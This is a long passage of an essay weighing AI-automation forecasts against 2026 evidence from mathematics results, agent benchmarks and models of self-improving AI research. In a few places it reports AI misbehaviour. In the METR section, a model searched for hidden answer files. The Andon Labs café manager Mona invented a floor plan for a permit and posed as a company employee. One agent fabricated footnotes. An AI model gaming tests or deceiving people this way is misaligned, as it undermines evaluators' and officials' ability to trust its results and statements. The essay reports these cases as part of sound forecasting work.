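Erdil asked Patel whether a reasoning model had ever come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. Erdil had never seen one. Models could recall more theorems than any person, yet they had not found similarities between fields, even ones minor enough for a Sunday magazine puzzle. Patel pointed out that reasoning models were only six months old. Besiroglu thought that was a long time, given how much mathematics they had produced. Patel also relayed a view he associated with the writer Scott Alexander, that nobody had trained models to look for such connections and that doing so would not take much more computing power.

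A model found a connection of this kind thirteen months later. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives an example with nine dots, where a straight line has 8 such pairs and a three-by-three grid has 12. For large *n*, a carefully scaled grid gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen in every arrangement. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed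 that δ can be 0.014.

The improvement came from algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had not expected to bear so deeply on the question. Erdős's grid is closely related to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose additional symmetries produce more pairs of points at the same distance. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics.

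The mathematicians who checked the proof disagree about how original it was. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified and more general version of the proof, along with the mathematicians' individual reflections. Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas", and Thomas Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. Others were less impressed when they spoke to Scientific American. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one, and said the model had not credited similar ideas in the literature. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, agreed that it had invented nothing fundamentally new. But the proof meets Erdil's lower standard,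 which was one interesting recombination.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 went further. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many people considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of their roles. He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me".

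One of Claude's suggestions shows what Alpöge had in mind. Mathematicians proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis long ago, with an argument that depends on functions being zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to that repetition, so Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain would have about √*X* links when used to study the primes up to a number *X*. Alpöge expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

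The announcement surprised forecasters. In July, the expected date for a proof on the prediction site Metaculus was in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was still 2035. Mowshowitz cautions, however, that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers.

Some objections to the proof concern understanding. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it within a day. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, points out that no human has read it through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI results of 2026 don't. This raises a serious question about what mathematics is for, but it matters less for forecasting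 automation, because an employer who wants a correct answer can often use one that nobody fully understands.

These results support the paradox but count against one use Erdil made of it. In December 2024 he predicted early success in abstract mathematics, which came faster than almost anyone expected. In April 2025 he took models' lack of original ideas as a sign that research would be hard to automate, but models no longer lack them. Besiroglu's version, that models were poor at seeing which directions were worth pursuing, has held up better, since people chose the problem in both cases and Alpöge also chose the approach. The results fit the rival explanation at least as well, because a proof in Lean is among the easiest things for a machine to check.

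### Sight and movement

At the other end of Erdil's list, the evidence on perception looks favourable, but the way researchers gathered it weakens that support. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

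Yet the five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8 percent only when they had to answer four related questions correctly on all four attempts at each. The leading models can usually see what is in the picture, but not reliably, and for an employer that may be nearly as bad as not seeing it at all. This shortfall is still much smaller than the gap Moravec described.

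Kelly and colleagues also selected questions in a way that was bound to make the paradox look true, keeping a starting question only if people would find it easy and at least one of five models had failed it. The 73 percent also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, found consistent weaknesses in models, but it has a similar limitation because it includes only tasks that people find easy.

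*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) offers a more useful comparison. It tested 24 models on questions that require both looking at a picture and reasoning about it. Of 8,573 failures, 53 percent were errors of perception, such as missing a decisive detail or mistaking one person for another. Another 41 percent were failures to infer something that the picture implies but doesn't show. Only 5 percent were errors of abstract reasoning. Because the same questions required all these skills, the results are better evidence that logic is no longer the weak point. The failures of inference don't fit a simple division between seeing and thinking, since such inferences draw on common sense and involve both.

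In physical work, Erdil's order has held up so far. No robot can take over from a plumber or a car mechanic, and even the optimistic blogger Bayesian Investor doesn't expect robots to be as capable as a typical worker until around 2030. Driving fits the order less well. It depends on quick perception and control, yet driverless cars now carry passengers on public roads, while people still do most office jobs that require no physical work. Erdil's framework allows for this, because he expects large amounts of training data to make up for worse algorithms, and driving generates plenty of data. Even so, progress was slow. The driverless-car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

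Tasks that Moravec's paradox suggests will be automated late are not necessarily far off. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks running on graphics chips transformed it around 2012. Most of the underlying ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. A similar advance in robotics would be just as hard to foresee.

The timing of robots matters a lot for explosive growth but much less for Erdil's date of 2045, which covers only jobs that people can do at a computer. Plumbers and surgeons could remain irreplaceable for decades without delaying that milestone. The paradox implies a long wait for the automation of remote work only if agency, like sight and movement, is a skill that evolution has refined. Erdil's evidence for that is mostly an analogy with animals.

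## What a whole job demands: agency, long contexts and mixed media

Evolution offers little guidance on how soon AI will acquire agency, so Besiroglu looked to the recent history of AI. In the April 2025 interview, he counted the major abilities AI had gained over about ten years and asked how many more it would need to do remote work.

### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu counted three major abilities that AI had gained. It learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then to use language well, and then to reason abstractly, which includes coding and mathematics. Over roughly the same period, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. That is about one major ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of computing power. He told Patel that remote work might also require agency, coherence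 over very long tasks, and full multimodal understanding, meaning the ability to handle text, images, sound and video together as people do.

At one every three years, three more abilities would take nine years, to 2034, well before Erdil's 2045. This count gives a later date only if computing power becomes harder to add. Besiroglu thought AI companies could afford perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the past pace, they would reach that limit by about 2029 and gain one more ability. After that, training runs could grow only as chips became cheaper and the economy larger. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin says the price of computing power fell about 30 percent a year over the past decade. If that continued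 and the economy grew 3 percent a year, training runs could grow tenfold roughly every six years.

Besiroglu did not turn his count into a date, but these figures are enough to do so.

| Abilities still missing | Arrival at one every three years | Arrival at one per three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2031 | about 2044 |
| 3 | 2034 | about 2062 |
| 6 | 2043 | after 2100 |

The dates in the last column are probably too late. Better software would keep increasing what each chip can do, and AI that could do some jobs would enlarge the economy that pays for the chips. Even so, the slowdown in the growth of computing power adds 13 years to the wait for two abilities and 28 years to the wait for three.

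The other difficulty is that the abilities in this table can be counted in different ways. Agency and long-task coherence may be a single ability, since nobody can pursue a goal for a month while forgetting what they did last week. Someone else might add learning on the job, reliability and dealing with difficult colleagues. The abilities AI has already gained can be counted differently too. Adding image recognition, speech and translation brings the decade's total to six and doubles the pace. The forecast stays the same if past and future abilities are divided equally finely, but nobody can check that they have been, because people often discover that a job needs some skill only when a machine lacks it.

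### Whether existing models only need "unhobbling"

Patel put the opposite view, which he credited to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that existing models are already an early form of general intelligence but are "hobbled" by the way companies train and use them. They learn mostly from text and have hardly any experience of an office's email and chat. They also start each job with a few minutes' worth of background, while a human colleague has had months to absorb it. Turning a language model into ChatGPT took only about 1 percent more computing power, and teaching models to reason also took a small fraction of the total. If agency is similar, it needs a modest amount of extra training, not three more orders of magnitude of computing power.

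Besiroglu replied that people could have said the same of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. They would have been wrong to call it a miniature general intelligence that only needed some text to read. He thought reasoning looked easy only because of the years of work that came before it. A team attempting it in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and a way to make the model run fast enough to practise. Besiroglu expected agency to look simple in hindsight too, perhaps in three to five years, once researchers had done a similar amount of groundwork.

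Patel thought the situation had changed since 2015, because researchers now had a model to build on. Erdil answered that AlphaZero had also looked like something to build on, but it didn't work very well when researchers tried to apply it to mathematics and other fields.

AlphaZero shows that an impressive system can be a poor foundation, but it knew only board games, whereas a language model can discuss almost any job. Erdil's better example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red* without special training. Claude would probably have given decent advice if asked how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. Patel said Claude only had to connect what it knew to what it did, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

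In programming, it turned out to be easier than he implied. Wiblin recounts that in December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to do substantial projects alone. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved learning on the job or the other supposed obstacles. He attributes the change to larger models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a score for each attempt), which made mistakes at each step rarer. Such gains multiply over a long task. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of steps has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps, but cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent raises that chance to 90 percent. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like a new ability. This favours Aschenbrenner's view, at least for work that a computer can check.

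### A shortage of places to practise

In their May 2025 essay, Erdil and colleagues came closer to this view. They accepted that models learn much less efficiently than brains, but blamed models' lack of agency mainly on a shortage of data. They argued that if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980, no amount of computing power would have made up for the missing data. They thought models learning to do office work in 2025 had the same problem.

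Models practised in crude simulated workplaces. The standard connection to Slack, a workplace chat program, could not search old messages or deliver notifications, and most simulations did not let a model work with more than two people at once. The proposed solution was to train models first on records of professionals at work, so that they would succeed some of the time, and then to use reinforcement learning in much richer simulations. With enough variety, models were expected to learn to improve from their own successes and failures in real jobs.

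Grading the work is the hard part. A computer can check whether a change to a program passes a set of tests. It is much harder to judge whether another engineer will be able to maintain the code next year, or whether the model understood a customer who didn't quite know what they wanted. Companies can buy more simulations, so a shortage of them is a weak reason to expect a 20-year wait. A lack of good ways to grade the work could delay automation for much longer than that shortage would.

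This is also why the authors expect AI to start automating software engineering early but finish late. They compare AI to compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. People now write almost no machine code by hand, and web developers can do in a few lines what took pages of code in 2000, yet the number of software engineers has grown. As AI takes over the coding, the authors expect engineers to spend more time deciding what to build, planning features and coordinating teams. An AI that could do all of that could do nearly anything a person does at a computer.

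The first half of the prediction came true quickly. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted, and each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, according to company figures that Wiblin discusses. Anthropic still employed engineers, who had presumably moved to other parts of the job.

### Tests with clear answers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress on long tasks and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled contractors to do most of them to measure how long they take a person. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The model's "time horizon" is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means that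 the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

When Patel raised this measure in April 2025, horizons were doubling about every seven months, a rate that would take them to a month or more by 2030. METR (2026) later extended its set of tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days since GPT-2. But Wiblin reports that horizons have doubled about every four months since mid-2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released the following February. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons were only 49 and 70 minutes. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but an employer who can't check everything would care more about the shorter horizons.

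METR soon ran short of difficult tasks and now considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The models also began to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, sometimes looked for hidden files containing the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. But some models can evidently do much longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes an Epoch AI report that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a task that would probably take an engineer weeks.

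METR largely accepts Erdil's complaint that such tests are much tidier than real work. Its contractors start each task knowing nothing about the project, so they resemble new hires. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Retrying doesn't always help, because a model succeeds on every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and fails every attempt at another third.

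Horizons are also much shorter for work done by looking at a screen and clicking. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts them at 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so five hours becomes three to eight minutes. They have grown at a similar rate, about two doublings a year, so screen work is roughly three years behind programming. This is good evidence that Besiroglu's third ability is missing, but it also suggests that the wait for it will be short. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to OpenAI, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken 75 minutes.

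GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers more of the economy. Experienced workers from 44 occupations, such as estate agents and financial advisers, set tasks from their own jobs, and graders compare a model's answer with a person's. At launch, the best models beat the human answer about 40 percent of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time. But the later graders were AI models, and people might have preferred the human answer more often. Each task also comes with clear instructions and everything needed to do it.

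*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of job tasks, gives a less dramatic picture. It tested 41 language models on examples of 6,648 tasks from the US government's list of what workers do. People with experience of each job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored 7 or higher, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better.

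When a task took people ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points, a much smaller drop than on METR's tests. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the size of this drop may depend on how many steps rely on earlier ones. If so, much office work takes a long time because it has many separate parts, and an early mistake doesn't ruin the rest. Staying coherent over long tasks would then be less of an obstacle than Besiroglu supposed. The study also found steady improvement across most tasks, which doesn't fit his picture of large abilities arriving one at a time.

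But the study measured written answers to written requests, so it may have left out what makes long tasks hard. Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. If recent progress continues, which they describe as a fast scenario, they expect models to produce usable answers for 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030. Even a 97 percent success rate falls short of what replacing a worker would require. In a job with twenty separate tasks, a model with that rate would complete all of them without a failure about 54 percent of the time, or 8 percent of the time if its success rate were 88 percent.

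### Work closer to a whole job

Models do much worse on work that more closely resembles what clients pay for. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the projects were worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though some of the gain came from better software around the model.

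AA-Briefcase, launched around July 2026, gives a model a month's worth of work in fields such as product management. The model must sort through thousands of disorganised files and satisfy people who want different things. Wiblin reports that Fable did many individual parts well but met all of a task's requirements only about 3 percent of the time.

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. The typical final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Models rarely try to work out how to win, which apparently involves bargaining very hard with suppliers and selling high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. The scores are hard to interpret because some newer models do worse after training that makes them less ruthless.

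Andon Labs has gone further and put AI models in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a real shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered enough food. Mona also made up a floor plan for a permit application, bought 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and posed as an Andon Labs employee while applying for an alcohol licence. After two months, the café had sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its manager, Luna, handled the daily work fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

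Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people fail too. The details of how Mona ran the café are better evidence about its agency than the losses are. Mona was persistent enough to follow a procedure through several government offices, but it lacked the common sense to check whether there was a stove.

Epoch AI has tried the same thing with its own jobs. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents three of his regular tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page, writing an article, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. They failed at all three. The last task takes Ho two tedious hours. One agent copied the text correctly but made up the footnotes. Ho gave each task an even chance of being automated at some point between late 2027 and early 2029, but expected to keep his job for longer because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do.

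By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye had expanded the trial to 11 tasks (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks. In November, Hong tested their successors and four other models and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

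A newer test makes the gap look smaller. ORGWorld runs models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the organisation's rules still apply. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. If the simulation is realistic, the best model can already get through most working days unsupervised, though employers wouldn't keep a person who failed three days out of ten.

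### Why clear and messy tasks give different pictures

Part of the explanation is that clear answers make a task easier both to test and to learn. Researchers want benchmarks that a computer can grade quickly, so they choose tasks with clear answers. AI companies need automatic grades for reinforcement learning, so they train models on similar tasks. Benchmarks therefore tend to measure the work on which models have improved most. Ho compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

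Measured performance also depends on how the work is judged. METR (2026) describes asking Opus 4.6 to build text versions of two card games, which came out mostly playable but somewhat broken. The tester's general impression was that AI work looks good at first and worse the longer one examines it, while first impressions of a person's work are more reliable. A grader who spends ten minutes on an answer may therefore approve something that would cause trouble in a real office. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people assess the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

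These findings support Erdil's claim that jobs contain far more than the tasks people associate with them. They give weaker support to a date of 2045. There is no common scale for comparing progress on clear and messy work, so nobody knows whether the gap is closing, which Wiblin considers one of the most important open questions in forecasting. But results on messy work are rising fast from a low base, and two decades leaves a lot of time for further improvement.

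### Finishing an unfamiliar video game

Patel asked the authors what would change their minds. Besiroglu suggested testing whether an AI could finish an arbitrary game from the online game shop Steam. The game should have come out after the model was trained, so that the model could not have read tutorials or discussions of earlier versions. Most such games are not very hard for people. Success would be a "substantial update" for him, because the model would have to combine agency, memory and the use of images in an unfamiliar environment.

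At the time, models often lost track of what had happened even in text-only games. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* found that as a game's history grew longer, models acted as if they had picked up objects they hadn't, or walked in circles.

The closest thing to Besiroglu's test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The organisers have made 25 games public and keep another 110 private (*Schema*, 2026), so a model can't have studied the games that count towards its score.

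*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring method that rewards learning quickly as well as winning. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. An AI that finishes a level in 40 actions when a typical person needed 20 scores 25 percent.

Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned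 to finish the games.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later scored 100 percent, but only on the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

The setups differ mostly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses older material when there is too much of it. That change alone raised the same model's score by 37 points. This is a clear case of unhobbling, since what looked like poor long-context competence was largely the result of the surrounding software discarding information.

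ARC-AGI-3 meets Besiroglu's demand for novelty, and arguably exceeds it, because commercial games usually explain their controls. But it falls well short on length and variety. Human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes each, whereas many games on Steam last ten hours or more. The puzzles also change only when the player moves, always respond in the same way to the same action, and have a fixed goal. ARC Prize itself says the puzzles don't represent the open-endedness of the real world and that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence.

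Commercial games offer a more natural test, though the evidence so far comes from an easy kind of game. In *Slay the Spire*, players build a deck of cards and fight turn-based battles. Epoch AI found that models could barely win it in the spring of 2026, but that by October the best were winning over 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest. Models were also improving quickly at the sequel, which *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) notes was released only in March 2026. The sequel is new enough for Besiroglu's test, but he had ruled out games with well-known predecessors, and people have been discussing the original online for years.

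Learning from experience has proved harder to demonstrate. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played *Earthborne Rangers*, a long, fairly obscure wilderness game, 30 times each. They could take notes between games, but in July they showed no improvement and scored far below expert players. A person who learned nothing from 30 attempts at a task would struggle in any office job. In October GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on more than half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

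## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more computing power

An AI system that can't yet do a whole office job could still bring transformative AI earlier than a forecast of 2045 if it were good enough at AI research. Erdil doubts that a software-only singularity would get far, because AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments. If he is wrong, self-improvement might supply the missing abilities within a few years, whatever the trend in revenue.

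### When the loop speeds up

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the loop with a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the research effort. Efficiency then grows at the rate

θ × *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

where θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find as software improves. If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work.

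Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come sooner if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1, while progress slows if *r* is less than 1.

In the equations, any *r* above 1 leads to infinite efficiency in a finite time, though it can take years. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 0.6. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take seven and a half years in total. If *r* is 2, the total would be 32 months. If *r* is 0.83, each doubling takes 9 percent longer than the one before.

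The figure of 0.83 is Epoch AI's estimate for computer chess, where the data are best because the developers of the program Stockfish measure the effect of every change they make. The estimate's standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Tests take computer time, so this *r* already reflects experiments as well as ideas.

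Epoch AI also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but each relied on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers, and a value below 1 remained possible in every field. The vision figures also concern the computing power needed to train a program, not the number of AI researchers a chip can run. For the US economy as a whole, *r* is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so the returns to research do seem unusually high in software.

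Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. It concludes that software is probably improving faster, which in its model means that the feedback loop of AI improving AI software would speed up.

Erdil and Barnett, who make the economic-integration case, wrote in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI that a software-only singularity is about as likely as not if progress requires only research effort. But they argue that progress also requires experiments.

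### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe two inputs that can partly replace each other:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research in March 2025, so Erdil and Barnett used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing.

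With σ at 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Suppose *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 today and the two inputs have equal weight, so α is 0.5. As the number of AI researchers grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and *Y* approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which is about 5. Unlimited researchers, however brilliant, would make progress only about five times as fast as today. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets about six.

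The result is very sensitive to σ, as the formula shows for a fixed stock of chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the research labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure where this claim came from, but the formula gives a similar answer. At the start, 1 percent more research labour raises the combined research effort by only half a percent, so the loop speeds up only if *r* is above 2. Once labour has grown tenfold, another 1 percent raises the combined effort by about 0.27 percent, and *r* would have to be above 3.7.

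A bottleneck can therefore be serious even at an elasticity much higher than 0.7. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses an elasticity of exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on the pace. It gives compute two-thirds of the weight in research, based on figures for an AI lab. Since AI researchers could then expand only the remaining third, the effective value of *r* falls by about two-thirds, to below 1.

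But a feedback loop that fades can still make AI software much more efficient first. By one common estimate, AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. At five times that pace, its efficiency would increase about 240-fold in a year, at least until the easier ideas ran out. That could bring Erdil's date forward by several years without a singularity. His late date therefore also depends on his claim that AI won't be able to do a researcher's whole job much before it can do most other remote jobs.

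### The evidence that chips hold research back

The first piece of evidence is that, among the kinds of software studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at a rate of three to four times a year. If progress depends on experiments, the two should grow together.

The correlation between computing power and AI progress doesn't show that one causes the other, though, because rising investment could explain both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading labs also grew two- to threefold a year, so the same reasoning would show that progress depends on people. Erdil and Barnett accept that we can't tell from the correlation how far researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

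They also point out that important innovations tend to come from labs with many chips. Those labs also attract the most sought-after researchers, so it is hard to tell which advantage matters more. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial counterexample, since it seemed to match OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. But limited compute is much less of an obstacle to catching up than to leading. DeepSeek was following a path that OpenAI had already found, and it may have trained its model partly on other models' output.

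Erdil's third argument is that many innovations help only in large models. If so, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find them and would gain little from them. The best evidence is a 2025 study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Anson Ho discusses in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The study compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In a training run of 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP it was 26 times as efficient, and the extrapolated gain at 10^23 FLOP is more than 20,000-fold.

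Most of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Years of apparently steady invention may therefore have been mostly the growing benefit of two old ideas as training runs got bigger. A million AI researchers could not repeat that gain without more chips. However, the largest experiments in the study used 10^18 FLOP, so the headline figure comes from extending the trend by five orders of magnitude.

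Better data may explain much of the rest. Companies now filter the text models are trained on, write practice material for them, and train small models to imitate large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the computing power. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by Erdil's account. AI researchers could perhaps keep producing better data on the chips they already have.

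Ho thinks software efficiency may be improving tenfold a year, compared with the threefold rate used in earlier estimates of *r*. The faster rate would make a singularity more likely. But if most of the improvement came from larger training runs, research effort contributed less to it, and the true *r* is lower. He leans against a software-only singularity and gives about a 15 percent chance that efficiency could improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

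Erdil and Barnett also argue that programmers' tools have automated more and more of research for decades, yet scientific progress has not sharply accelerated. This is weak evidence against AI research speeding itself up, because both sides expect the tasks still left to humans to limit progress until AI can do nearly all of them.

### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson considers the compute bottleneck one of the best objections to a software-only singularity, but he thinks factories are a poor guide to its severity. In studies of manufacturing, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by a factor of about two, while the loop would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most of these studies also cover short periods. Over decades, economies behave as if the elasticity were close to 1, perhaps because people invent methods that suit whatever has become plentiful.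 Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

The factory figures also count workers without adjusting for their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a lab would progress if its typical researchers were all as good as its best one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, better researchers alone would speed up progress by more than the ceiling of five, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

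His strongest reply is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, so it can run twice as many experiments on such models. If the computing power needed for an experiment falls as fast as the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the supply of both grows together, and the elasticity of substitution between them hardly matters because neither limits the other.

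A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these experiments must grow as fast as the models do. But over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen. Davidson argues that if these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but it doesn't show how much faster progress might have been with more large experiments.

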